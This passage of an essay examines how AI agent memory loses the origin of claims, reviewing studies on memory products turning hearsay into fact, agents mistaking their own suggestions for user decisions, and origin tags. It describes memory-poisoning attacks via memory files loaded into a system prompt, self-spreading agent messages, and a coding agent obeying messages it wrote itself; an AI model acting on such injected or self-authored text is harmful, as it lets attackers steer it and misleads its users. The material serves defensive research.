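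General AI-text detectors have this problem too, and they make more errors. If the open detector from the web study by Visokay and colleagues did as well on 1,000 tickets, 100 of them written by the agent, as it did on English text, it would correctly flag 72 of the agent's tickets and wrongly flag about 40 from staff. More than a third of the flagged tickets would then be human reports, and the agent would mistake 28 of its own tickets for someone else's.

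The last fallback is to ask the model whether it wrote the text. Dwyer's examples give little reason to trust its answer, since they include a coding agent that attributed its own message to the user within a single session. A model might recognize its usual style, but text from another user's session with the same model would have that style too.

Even an agent that recognizes its own writing fairly well would often mistake staff tickets for its own. Suppose it is right 80% of the time for both kinds of ticket, and one ticket in ten is its own. When it judges that it wrote a ticket, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of only 31%. The agent should therefore give the ticket partial weight. If Monday's signal left it 80% confident of a leak, an independent report from an equally reliable technician would raise that to 94%. Allowing for the 31% chance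 that the ticket is its own and adds no evidence, its confidence should be about 90%.

That figure depends on guesses about how often the agent files tickets and how well it recognizes its own. If shutting down the pump would be expensive, the agent could ask the staff whether one of them filed the ticket, or send someone to look at the pump.

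## How summarising removes the origin of a claim

A claim can lose its origin inside the agent's own store, before it reaches any outside system. Suppose a plant engineer types, "The night shift thinks pump 3 may be dripping, but I haven't looked." The agent writes a note, "Engineer reports possible drip at pump 3". At the end of the week it summarises its notes and writes, "Pump 3 was dripping on Monday night". The note leaves out the night shift, so the engineer looks like the witness. The summary then leaves out the engineer and the word "possible", and adds a date that makes the line look like an inspection log entry.

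The final line may well be true, but it looks like stronger evidence than the remark was. Suppose the night shift makes such a remark about 60% of leaking pumps and 30% of sound ones. The remark has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should raise an agent's confidence in a leak from 50% to 67%. If a logged inspection has a likelihood ratio of 9, an agent that mistakes the summary for an inspection will go from 50% to 90%.

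Repeated rewriting probably makes this worse. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed memories that language models extracted from conversations and then consolidated several times. They counted changes in an event's status, such as a plan recorded as something that had happened. The share of memories with such a change rose from 15.8% at extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round with Gemma, and from 12% to 92.6% with Qwen. Errors about when events happened became almost as common. Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive because the set of memories also changed between rounds.

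### A passing remark about Alice

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what two agent memory products, mem0 and LangMem, do to a passing remark. Both use a language model to turn conversations into standalone facts. In one test message, a user complains about a broken coffee machine and mentions that Alice "made admin last Friday". mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." In the main experiment, a second agent read such a record and decided which of Alice's requests to grant. Her real role was viewer, which permits much less than admin.

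Both products rewrote the planted remark as a confident statement of fact in every case, while a store that kept each message word for word never did. With mem0's record, each of five models granted every request an administrator could make and refused only those that required an owner, so the 72% they granted reflects the mix of requests.

The contrast between the stores is less informative than it looks. Kwon describes the planted remarks as hedged, but most were casual statements without a "maybe" or a "probably". The test counted a remark as rewritten if the stored text stated the admin role without an attributing word such as "said" or "noted". The word-for-word store put "user:" in front of every message, which counted as attribution, so its score of zero was guaranteed. Keeping the original wording also protected only one of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred the doubtful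 requests to a person, while the other four still granted 72%.

A smaller test with real hedges gives better evidence that hedges get lost. Kwon gave remarks about twelve people to Zep, a memory product that stores facts as a graph and updates them over time. Zep never stored a remark that someone was "probably" an admin as a plain fact, but it stored 11 of the 12 remarks that began with "rumor has it" as plain facts. It also dropped the source of all twelve claims that had one, although it kept the original messages alongside the graph.

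This kind of error can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an admin but had since lost the role. When the conversation included the change, both products recorded it and the agent made no wrong grants. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the old role, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each figure is based on 16 requests, four in each of four conversations.

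Summarizing only partly explains these results. The word-for-word store, which Kwon didn't run in this test, would also have kept the outdated remark. But rewriting made the remark's age harder to judge. LangMem stored that Alice was promoted "last week", which misleads anyone who reads it a month later. The mem0 record gave an approximate date for the promotion but didn't show when anyone had last confirmed the role.

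When Kwon told the model that extracts facts to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on statements that users had made confidently. All of these scenarios were small and constructed, so they don't show how often such errors happen in real use.

### The same claim from two sources

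Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, ran a much larger test called AuthMem-Bench. They made seven pairs of histories from each of 50 customer service conversations, 350 pairs in all. The two histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, differing only in who made the claim. In one pair, the user says in the first history that their home city is Asterhaven, and in the second a lookup tool returns a third party's report that it is. The agent may rely on the city when it later acts for the user only if the user stated it.

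The researchers gave each history to seven language models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. They adapted five of these sets from mem0, LangMem and two other products, so the results apply to the instructions and not to the complete products. A false upgrade occurs when the model stores a claim from a tool or the assistant as if it were the user's own fact, decision or rule. For the report about Asterhaven, a false upgrade would be storing "The user's home city is Asterhaven".

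False upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of the claims that the user had not made, stored 8.2% with their source, and left out 74%. So about two thirds of the claims they kept lost their source. The average rate of false upgrades ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The one exception was GPT-5.5 with an older set of instructions from mem0, which succeeded only because it stored none of the 350 claims from tools and assistants and so had none to upgrade. It did store 184 of the 350 claims made by users, so this selective storage is fairly useful if permission is the only concern. But sensor signals also reach an agent as tool results, so a maintenance agent that stored claims this way might lose its instrument readings while keeping what engineers told it.

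Zhan and colleagues marked the claim in each history and told the models to store it, so that forgetting a claim would not be mistaken for keeping its source. False upgrades rose to 55.8%. When the models were also told to preserve who said the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, false upgrades fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims as before. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the worst model with ordinary instructions but was the best with these, at 0.6%, so it could keep a source when asked. GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7%.

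### What the lost source does to later actions

Next, Zhan and colleagues gave the models a stored claim and a task that depended on it. They compared how often a model acted when the claim's source permitted the action with how often it acted when the source did not.

| What the model saw | Acted without permission | Acted with permission |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
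| The claim alone, with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source, and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim alone, with the strictest label on every record | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When the record had no source or label, models acted about equally often in both cases because nothing distinguished them. Putting the strictest label on everything prevented most forbidden actions, but also most permitted ones.

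The researchers supplied the correct labels in this test, so a final test had a model predict them instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max picked the message each memory came from, and ordinary code turned that message's author into a label. Without labels, the agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With the predicted labels, it never did, and it completed about as many permitted tasks as before (40% against 39.7%).

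The result also held for the 70 pairs that the researchers did not use to choose the models, where forbidden actions fell from ten to none. But all the pairs come from only 50 conversations, so the true rate of forbidden actions with labels could be as high as about 7%. Labels also can't restore claims that the agent didn't store. It stored only 256 of the 350 claims that users made themselves, which helps explain why it completed so few permitted tasks.

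### When the agent's suggestion becomes the user's decision

In 50 of the pairs, the claim that needs the user's permission starts as a lasting choice that the assistant proposes and the user neither accepts nor repeats. At the plant, for example, the maintenance agent might suggest running pump 3 at half speed, and the engineer might change the subject. A memory that "the engineer decided to run pump 3 at half speed" would then give the agent's idea a human's authority. Ward believed something like this had happened when an agent cited a decision he had never made. AuthMem-Bench shows that ordinary summarising can cause this kind of error.

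Across the 49 combinations, the models recorded the suggestion as the user's decision in 13% of cases, kept its source in 14.4%, and left it out in the rest. They lost the source of nearly half of the suggestions they kept, compared with about two thirds of all claims. But when the source was missing, models acted on the suggestion in 68% of trials, the highest rate for any kind of claim in the benchmark.

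Models acted on genuine decisions by the user almost as often (67.4%), and the task was a low-risk change to the user's settings, so this doesn't show that models put special trust in their own ideas. It is more worrying that stating the source made little difference. When the stored sentence attributed the idea to the assistant, models still acted on it in 62.6% of trials. A correct label reduced this to 17.7%, and a label together with the attribution to 11.7%, but both rates were again the highest for any kind of claim.

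In the final test, forbidden actions based on suggestions fell from 5 in 50 to none when predicted labels were used. However, the model that predicted the labels had encountered few of the agent's own statements. It agreed with a reference model on 98.7% of 4,453 memories, but about 80% of these came from users and only 19 came from the assistant. Of those 19, it labeled 13 correctly and attributed four to the user and two to a tool. Nineteen records are too few for a firm conclusion, but the high overall accuracy is weak evidence that the model labels self-authored records correctly.

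The maintenance agent's software can log the author of each message as it arrives, so it wouldn't have to guess the author later. It only needs to keep the link between each memory and the messages it came from.

### Keeping the original words

The simplest way to keep that link is to store the messages themselves. *Rethinking How to Remember*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, says that extracting facts makes relevant entries easier to find, but that discarding the raw dialogue loses details permanently. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to "use type hints everywhere". A summary that the user "prefers type hints" drops the word "everywhere" and turns an instruction into a preference.

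An compared saving verbatim pieces of text with saving extracted facts in an otherwise identical system. The system answered 43.9% of questions about the LoCoMo conversations correctly with verbatim text and 28% with extracted facts. On LongMemEval, the figures were 67.4% and 45.4%. Part of the difference came from the size of the stored pieces, but further tests suggested that most of it came from lost wording. Storing both together caused no detectable loss of accuracy, so an agent can use extracted facts as an index and still keep the original text.

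The verbatim store cost 65% more per question, but it was right more often, so the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $12.50 against $11.90 for extracted facts. The verbatim store was also worse at declining questions that the conversations couldn't answer. Extracted facts did much better in one artificial test, scoring 81% against about 25%. In that test, each planted fact already had the form that the extractor looks for, and the questions combined several facts.

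These tests measured recall, not whether an agent knows where a claim came from. A verbatim record helps an agent trace a claim to its source only if the author's name stays with the text. One method cuts conversations into overlapping pieces of 512 characters, which can separate a long message's hedge from its claim.

### Summaries that link to the source

A tiered store keeps short summaries for everyday use and the full record behind them. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TierMem. It saves the history in unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, a small model called a router checks whether the relevant summaries are enough to answer it. If not, the system opens the linked pages first and then searches more widely. For example, if a summary reduced a severe peanut allergy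 to "dietary preferences", the agent would have to read the original page to tell whether a snack was safe.

On LoCoMo, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% from summaries alone and 87.3% when it always consulted the original pages. It took 6.8 seconds per question instead of 17.2. The paper reports that it read 54% fewer tokens than the system that always used the originals, but this excludes the tokens the router reads. With those included, it read 46% fewer.

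The links made a modest difference. Without them, the system had to search all the pages when a summary was insufficient, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. Deciding when to open the original pages is a harder problem. The router identified only 72% of the questions that needed them. "Pump 3 was dripping on Monday night" seems to answer whether the pump leaked, so a router might never open the page where the engineer says she hadn't looked.

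Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, separate the contents of the store by what the agent may use them for. Their system, MemIR, has three main kinds of entry:

- Evidence consists of verbatim passages from the conversation.
- Retrieval cues, such as names, dates and topics, help the agent find things.
- Claims are statements that the agent may treat as facts, and each must link to at least one passage of evidence.

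A search can match any kind of entry, and the system then follows links from the match to claims. If a search for "pump 3" matches only a cue, the agent can use the cue to find a claim but can't treat the cue itself as a claim. The model that writes the answer receives each claim with its evidence and dates. In one example, a user plans something for 3 PM and later moves it to 4 PM. The search finds both claims, and the system answers with the later one and keeps the earlier one as history.

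MemIR averaged 48.3 points on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about conversations of roughly 100,000 tokens each, and the next best system averaged 40.7. It scored 37.5 for declining unanswerable questions, where the next best score was 25. On LoCoMo it led on most kinds of question, but on those that combine several facts it scored 70.2 with GPT-4.1-mini, behind the best system's 74.8. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing so many kinds of entry takes extra computation, but they don't measure how much.

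MemIR's rule prevents claims with no basis in the conversation, but the conversation includes the agent's own messages. If the agent says that pump 3 leaks, that sentence is a verbatim passage and could support the claim. The rule would need to exclude the agent's own passages, or at least mark them, before a link to evidence could show that a claim came from the world.

### Links that miss evidence

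All of these designs also depend on accurate links, which a model often writes. Liu and Zhao checked 400 model-written memories, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from another collection, HaluMem-Medium. The passages the models cited were not enough to support 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51% of the HaluMem-Medium memories. When Liu and Zhao included up to 12 more passages from earlier in each conversation, they found support for about 60% of the memories that had seemed unsupported.

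For those memories, the claim was sound but the list of sources was incomplete. A strict check against the cited passages would have discarded true information. The missing sources also make double counting harder to detect.

### Facts that do not add up

About a fifth of the 400 memories still lacked support after the wider search. Some of them combined true statements into something nobody had said. In one conversation, Tim says he is learning the violin, and elsewhere that he has been playing the piano again for about four months. The stored memory is that he "has been learning to play the violin for about four months". Each part has a source, and the whole memory passed a check against the cited passages.

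The same mistake at the plant could make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the sensor signals a leak at pump 3, and a technician finds a worn seal on pump 4. The agent writes "a worn seal is leaking at pump 3" and links this claim to both observations. The links are accurate, and an agent that counted them would find two independent root observations. But only the signal is about pump 3, and neither observation shows that a seal is the cause.

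Verifier models miss most such errors. Liu and Zhao had three models decide which memories to admit, each using three ways of checking. Depending on the model and method, they admitted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories. In the best case, sound memories were about 1.6 times as likely to pass as unsupported ones. About 80% of the memories were sound to begin with, so about 86% of those that passed would be sound.

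Plausible details seem to mislead the verifiers. In a controlled test, one model accepted 65% to 88% of invalid memories when the passages supported each part of the memory but not the connection between the parts. When the researchers replaced those passages with irrelevant text of the same length, the model accepted at most 10%.

Closer checking can also make verifiers reject sound memories. When Liu and Zhao asked the verifiers to confirm four additional statements, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of sound memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, while Qwen's barely changed. The maintenance agent could avoid part of the problem by storing the signal and the worn seal as separate records, each with its own source, and working out any connection between them only when a question requires it.

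## Whether models act on the tags they are shown

Storing each observation with its source helps only if the model that later reads the records takes the source into account. A tag in the prompt is just more text, so the model may ignore it. If the model does follow the tag, it may start to doubt sound records as well as bad ones.

### The same claim in different words

Kwon, who showed that memory products store passing remarks as unqualified facts, also tested how models respond to the wording of a stored claim. An agent received requests from Alice, whose true role was viewer, and could grant each one, deny it or escalate it to a person. Its memory held the false claim that Alice was an admin, in one of seven wordings. The table gives the share of requests that each model wrongly granted. The mix of requests made 81% the highest possible share, so a model that reached it had followed the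 claim completely.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| False official source ("system of record") | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
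| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three other false authorities, such as "Verified by IT", worked just as well as the "system of record". The models had little way of knowing these were false, because they had one statement about Alice's role, instructions to decide by role, and nothing to check the statement against. The row for "a user states" is more worrying, because a user's remark should count for less than an official record, and only Haiku treated it much differently.

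Kwon concludes that models respond to how confident a claim sounds, not to its source. The table mostly supports this, but attribution had some effect. It lowered Haiku's grant rate to 47%, and three models that had only granted less often when the claim said "probably" stopped granting when it said "a user thinks". "Thinks" is also a hedge, so the test can't separate the effect of attribution from that of hedging.

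When Alice was an admin but the memory falsely called her a viewer, all three models in that test denied every legitimate request, so they were not simply inclined to say yes. With a hedge, Sonnet and Llama no longer denied every request, but GPT-4o mini still did.

Some hedges worked much better than others. Words such as "probably" and "might" reduced wrong grants to between 0% and 13% on average, depending on the model. The rate was 0% to 27% with explicit remarks that nobody had confirmed the claim, and 27% to 54% with hearsay. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. This matters for agents' notes, where "the engineer reportedly saw a drip" is a natural way to record where a claim came from.

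Kwon also read the reasons the models gave for granting requests when Alice was "reportedly" an admin. GPT-4o mini and Llama didn't mention the doubt in any of their 19 grants. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 and granted the request anyway. A developer who sees an agent acknowledge a tag therefore can't assume the tag affected the decision.

Stronger models seem less likely to act on hedged claims. GPT-5.4, the best performer in these tests, never acted on claims marked "probably" and acted on hearsay only 5% of the time. Today's leading models may do at least as well. The scenarios were few and artificial, with 72 decisions per cell in the table, so the exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for agents in general.

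### An "unverified" label

In most memory systems, attaching a label would be easier than rewriting each claim. Kwon tried this with a passive label marking the stored value as unverified, and with an instruction to distrust the value and escalate any decision that depended on it. To check whether caution led to needless escalation, Kwon repeated the test with a correct memory, where the agent should have made the decision itself.

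| Model | Wrong grants: no label | Wrong grants: label | Wrong grants: instruction | Correct memory needlessly escalated: label | Correct memory needlessly escalated: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
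| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the label, GPT-4o mini made as many wrong grants as before and also escalated some correct memories. Sonnet became much safer but referred 42% of routine decisions to a person.

The label's effect also depended on the record it was attached to, so a developer who tested it on one kind of record would have learned little about its effect on another. In another test, Kwon put an "unverified" tag on the record that the product mem0 had written about Alice's promotion. Sonnet, which had been the most responsive model, still made 72% of the wrong grants it would have made without the tag. GPT-4o mini and Qwen, which had ignored the label before, made less than half as many wrong grants as they did without the tag.

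When the task was to keep a running total, the label had no effect. A model that started from a wrong subtotal carried the error through all five later steps. The label gave the model a reason to doubt the subtotal but no other number to use.

Kwon attributes the weakness of labels to their position. A label next to "Alice's clearance is admin" leaves the confident sentence intact, while "Alice is probably an admin" makes the doubt part of the claim. This fits the contrast between the two tables, where "recorded but never verified" stopped nearly every wrong grant and a separate label with much the same message often failed. On this view, a memory system should store "the night shift thinks pump 3 may be dripping" rather than "pump 3 is dripping [unverified]".

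The distrust instruction worked almost perfectly because the models followed it. It told them to escalate any decision that depended on the memory, and all of them did depend on it. This is encouraging for tags that come with instructions, but the instruction has to distinguish between cases. Neither the label nor the instruction could do that, since both were identical on true and false memories. A tag that appears on every record has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no evidence about whether a particular record is true.

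Labels that differ between records can work much better. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, correct origin labels prevented most forbidden actions without reducing permitted ones.

### A second source

Kwon then gave three of the models (Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama) an official staff directory that listed Alice's true role. All three now made every decision correctly, with no wrong grants or escalations. The prompt told them to check the memory against the directory, but Kwon reports that agents also followed the directory when the memory appeared as a plain statement with no warning. The improvement therefore came mainly from the extra information.

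The directory was always right, and the prompt called it authoritative. Since the same models had believed a false "system of record", they may have followed the directory because of that label. A test with an outdated directory and a correct memory would show whether they can weigh two sources or only defer to the more official one.

The directory also had to be independent of the memory. At the plant, the maintenance system would be a poor second source for the agent's note because it contains the agent's own ticket. The pressure log would be better because the agent doesn't write to it.

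### When the tag says "you wrote this"

None of the seven wordings attributed the claim to the agent, but another of Kwon's tests did. In that test, the model received a wrong answer with the supporting work removed, introduced by the words "You concluded the answer is". A second version presented the answer as unverified and recorded in an "earlier note".

| Model | Repeated the wrong answer: "You concluded" | Repeated the wrong answer: unverified note |
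|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75% | 0% |

Telling the models that they had reached the answer themselves didn't make them suspicious. But the test doesn't show that it made them more trusting, because the second version changed both the author and the verification status. The test also used only 16 cases per model. A cleaner test would change only the author, from "you concluded" to "a technician concluded".

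A developer adds the tag "written by this agent" so that the agent will give the record less weight. If the model treats its own earlier work as careful and well informed, the tag will lead it to give the record more weight instead.

A model could also favor its own text when no tag identifies the source. That text is likely to use phrasing and reasoning typical of the model, which may rate it higher because it is familiar, not because it is better. Repeated errors can have the same effect. If an agent misreads a log the same way twice, the note it wrote after the first reading will match the second.

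Researchers need questions with known answers to tell whether a model favors its own answers because they are better or because it wrote them. If a model favors its own wrong answers over another author's right ones, its approval is weaker evidence than a neutral reader's. Zhu and colleagues found more endorsed errors when an agent reflected on its own attempt than when separate models reviewed the lessons. However, the methods also differed in how much evidence the models had, so self-preference may not explain the whole difference.

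### A mark of origin in a store that feeds itself

Chen and colleagues tested tagging each record with its origin in the experiment where models answered one question 150 times and added each answer to the store. They set three conditions in advance, and each had to hold for at least four of the five models.

| Prediction | Models for which it held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The marks do no harm when one starting record in ten is false | 4 of 5 | Passed |
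| The marks make capture less likely when nine in ten are false | 2 of 5 | Failed |
| The marks make models less likely to copy false records | 3 of 5 | Failed |

Although the predictions failed, the marks had large effects in opposite directions. One model's copying rate fell from 80% to 22% with the marks, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. But each model had only three runs per condition, and the unmarked runs used for comparison had unusually low capture rates. Against a larger set of unmarked runs, the prediction about capture held for three models, which is still a failure. The paper doesn't give the wording of the marks, which Kwon's results suggest could matter a lot.

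Chen and colleagues then varied how well the marks tracked the truth. Contamination was lowest when the marks pointed to the true records and highest when they pointed to the false ones. When the researchers scrambled the marks so they carried no information, contamination was 0.856, compared with 0.664 for the midpoint between accurate and misleading marks. In all five models, contamination with scrambled marks was closer to the level with misleading marks than to the midpoint. Uninformative tags may therefore do harm, perhaps because models use them anyway.

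From this, Chen and colleagues conclude that marking origin helps only if the mark correlates with truth. In their store it did not, because an agent's answers were right about as often as the records it read. Their own data complicate this conclusion, since they had to withdraw their proposal that a mark's effect changes steadily with how well it tracks the truth. In two further tests with partly accurate marks, no model fit this pattern.

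The conclusion also overlooks that a mark of authorship can be useful even when it doesn't correlate with truth. Suppose the agent's notes and the staff's reports are equally reliable, so knowing who wrote a record doesn't help the agent judge which is more likely to be true. A second report of a leak at pump 3 should still make the agent more confident if it came from a technician, but not if it is the agent's own note about the sensor's signal. The agent can use the mark to tell which it is.

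This suggests that the failed prediction about capture was the wrong test. A perfect reader would use the marks to ignore its own answers and count only the ten starting records. If nine of those are false, it will keep concluding that the false figure is right, however many answers it adds, so correct use of the marks would make capture almost certain. If nine are true, it will keep giving the true figure and the store will stay clean. Marks of authorship should therefore help most in a store that began mostly true, where the team had predicted only that they would do no harm.

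Even a model that always uses tags correctly needs to find the original records. Suppose the store began with nine true records and one false one, and the agent has since added 150 answers. A search that returns eight records at random will miss all ten originals 59% of the time. The agent would then see from the tags that it had written all eight records. It would know to look further, but the search would have to let it filter by author.

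### Warning one agent about another

Argha, who works at the software company Arcade.dev, reports a much more encouraging result in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*. Argha added a short warning to stored context that another agent had written the context and that it might be out of date. In controlled tests, the warning cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

These numbers come from a conference talk summary that doesn't name the models, describe the tasks, define contamination or give the number of trials. The percentages are close to eight ninths and three ninths, so they could come from as few as nine trials each. The summary also doesn't report how often the warning led agents to reject sound context, a problem that Kwon's tests revealed. The warning combined authorship with staleness, so either might explain the improvement.

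The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* (2026), a blog post promoting the conference, repeats the figures without adding evidence. It calls the result a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary", which is fair. If the 33.3% rate applied independently to each bad record, an agent that read five would have an 87% chance of acting on at least one. Besides the warning, Argha's wider design records who wrote each item and when, links the item to the state of the relevant files so that a reader can detect changes, and rates the risk of each write.

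A warning can apparently work much better against text that a model can recognize. The blog post *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* describes research on messages that spread from agent to agent. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a short warning that such messages exist and that it should ignore them. They then tried more than 150 specially evolved messages, and none spread beyond one further agent. An agent can recognize such a message by its request to pass it on, and loses nothing by ignoring it. But the note "pump 3 leaks" looks like any other note, and the agent can't safely ignore it if it is true.

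### Where the text appears

A record's position in the prompt can work as a tag even if nobody intended it to. Cisco examined a version of the coding agent Claude Code that loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which holds the model's basic instructions. According to Cisco, models treated these lines as written by the user and followed them. An attacker who could write to the files could therefore give the agent orders that seemed to come from its user. The agent's own notes would presumably have gained the same authority.

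OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes an attack that required only ordinary steps from the developer. The developer copied a software project, let the agent help and approved the installation of a component, and the hostile text reached the agent's lasting memory. The fix moved users' memories out of the system prompt instead of labelling them.

Roles in a conversation have a similar weakness. An ordinary chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, and only special markers separate the words of the user, the model and its tools. The model learns what the markers mean from training, where the roles also differ in style. Users ask and instruct, tools return data, and the model explains. A model could therefore learn to identify the speaker partly by style, and mistake a note that sounds like a user's instruction for a real one. The coding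 agent that wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" and obeyed them may have made this mistake.

A researcher can find out whether a model follows a text's marker or its style by making the two conflict, for example by putting text that sounds like a user's order under the marker for a tool. If the model obeys the text, style has outweighed the marker. Tests in which the two always agree can't show which one the model follows.

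### Giving origin its own input

A developer could also put origin into the model's input separately from the text. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. A second vector can carry the origin:

input for a token = vector for the token + vector for its origin

A text tag leaves the word "leaks" in the same form whoever wrote it, so the model has to connect the word to a tag that may be hundreds of words away. An origin vector marks every word with its source. The software that runs the model sets the vector, so nobody can forge it by typing "according to the system of record" into a ticket. Origin vectors are close to the proposal by Ortega and colleagues that a word from the model and the same word from a user should be different symbols.

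The method has limits that more training would not remove. The software must be able to identify the origin, so a ticket that returns from the maintenance system without its tag would get the vector for a tool result. A single vector for "self-authored" also can't show which root observation a record is based on.

Training determines what the model does with the vector. If the examples teach it only whose instructions to obey, it may learn to refuse orders in a tool result but still count its own ticket as a second report of the leak. To learn to discount records that share a root, it would need examples in which there are several such records and the correct confidence stays at 80%.

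### What to expect from a tag in the prompt

These experiments measured whether models granted requests, repeated answers or took actions. None directly tested whether a model counts two records as one piece of evidence when it can see that they share a root. A simple test would be to show an agent the sensor's signal and the ticket, with and without their lineage, and ask how likely a leak is. Seeing the lineage should lower its answer from 94% to 80%.

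Until someone runs such a test, a developer can rely on a tag to give the model information it would otherwise lack, but not to make the model use that information correctly. The evidence favors tags that differ between records, state the doubt in the sentence itself, and point to something the agent can check. A tag for the ticket might read, "You filed this on Wednesday because of Monday's sensor signal. Nobody has inspected the pump since. Check the pressure log before acting."

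Models still make some errors when the tags are correct. At the error rates Zhan and colleagues measured with correct labels, an agent facing 100 decisions where it lacked permission to act would get about six wrong, or about 18 if the ideas were its own. That may be acceptable for choosing which pump to inspect next, but it is too many for deciding when to shut one down.

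## Counting, retracting and authorising by origin outside the model

A model may ignore a correct tag, but ordinary software can act on it every time. A program can work out how much evidence a set of records contains before the model reads them, and it can refuse an action after the model proposes it. The model still has to write sensible records and judge what they mean, but it no longer has to recognise that a ticket it wrote itself isn't independent evidence.

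### Counting root observations

Suppose the maintenance agent asks how likely it is that pump 3 leaks. A counting program would then:

1. Find every record in the store that bears on the question, including those a search would rank low.
2. Follow each record's input links back to items marked as observations, and list these as the record's roots. If a link is missing, mark the lineage as incomplete.
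3. Combine the lists and remove duplicates, so that each root appears once.
4. Merge roots that share a source of error, such as two readings from one sensor a minute apart.
5. Multiply the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each remaining root, and give the model the result along with the list.

On Thursday the program finds the signal, the note, the summary and the ticket. All four trace back to the signal, so there is only one root. The odds are 4 to 1, and the agent should be 80% confident.

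If a technician had looked at the pump and filed the ticket, the ticket's root would be that inspection. The program would then count two roots and report 94%, assuming the technician is as reliable as the sensor. If the ticket has lost its tag, the program can report a range of 80% to 94%. If someone has deleted the signal, the program can use the closest surviving copy, which is the note, with its likelihood ratio of 3.35. The summary and the ticket add nothing to it.

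The program should count roots rather than groups of overlapping records. Suppose a technician reads the agent's summary, inspects the pump and writes a report based on both. The report shares a root with the note, so a program that merged the two would count one item and stop at 80%. A program that counted roots would find two, the signal and the inspection, and reach 94%. Merging whole records makes sense only when the program doesn't know what each root contributes.

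Some steps still need judgment, such as deciding whether "pump 3 is dripping" and "low pressure at pump 3" are evidence about the same question. When nobody knows how the errors of two roots are related, covariance intersection is a cautious default.

### Counting before the agent stores a claim

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, use a similar count to help decide whether agents should store a claim. Their system, GovMem, collects similar observations from several agents and groups those that share a prompt, a tool, some earlier context or a parent event. Observations in the same group don't count as independent votes. GovMem then looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies before storing the claim, rejecting it or referring it to a person.

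The researchers tested it on synthetic cases and on 120 claims from their own project's records, which people had labeled.

| Test and rule | False share of stored claims | True claims stored automatically | Claims sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: count repetitions | 59.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic: count distinct sources | 62.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Synthetic: GovMem | 4.0% | 96% | 15.1% |
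| Project records: check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| Project records: dependency-aware rule | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Project records: send all dependent evidence to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |

The synthetic result is more impressive, but that benchmark was designed around the signals GovMem uses. On the project's records, the dependency-aware rule stored only 31 of the 120 claims and sent 83 to a person. A much simpler rule, which sent a claim to a person whenever its evidence wasn't independent, was about as safe and needed less review.

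The results on outside data were worse. Two reviewers examined 133 claims that had been chosen from other coding agents' records because they looked either promising or risky. The reviewers found none of them safe to store automatically, although the dependency-aware rule had accepted 72. Many of the claims rested on routine output from test programs, file listings or an agent's account of its own debugging. A program can trace such a claim to a real root and still be wrong to store it, because the root may not be evidence for the claim.

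GovMem can run as a separate agent that reviews what other agents want to store. Qi and colleagues point out that this makes the review procedure independent, but not the evidence it relies on. The reviewer therefore has to inspect the original events, not just another agent's summary of them.

### Stores that keep probabilities

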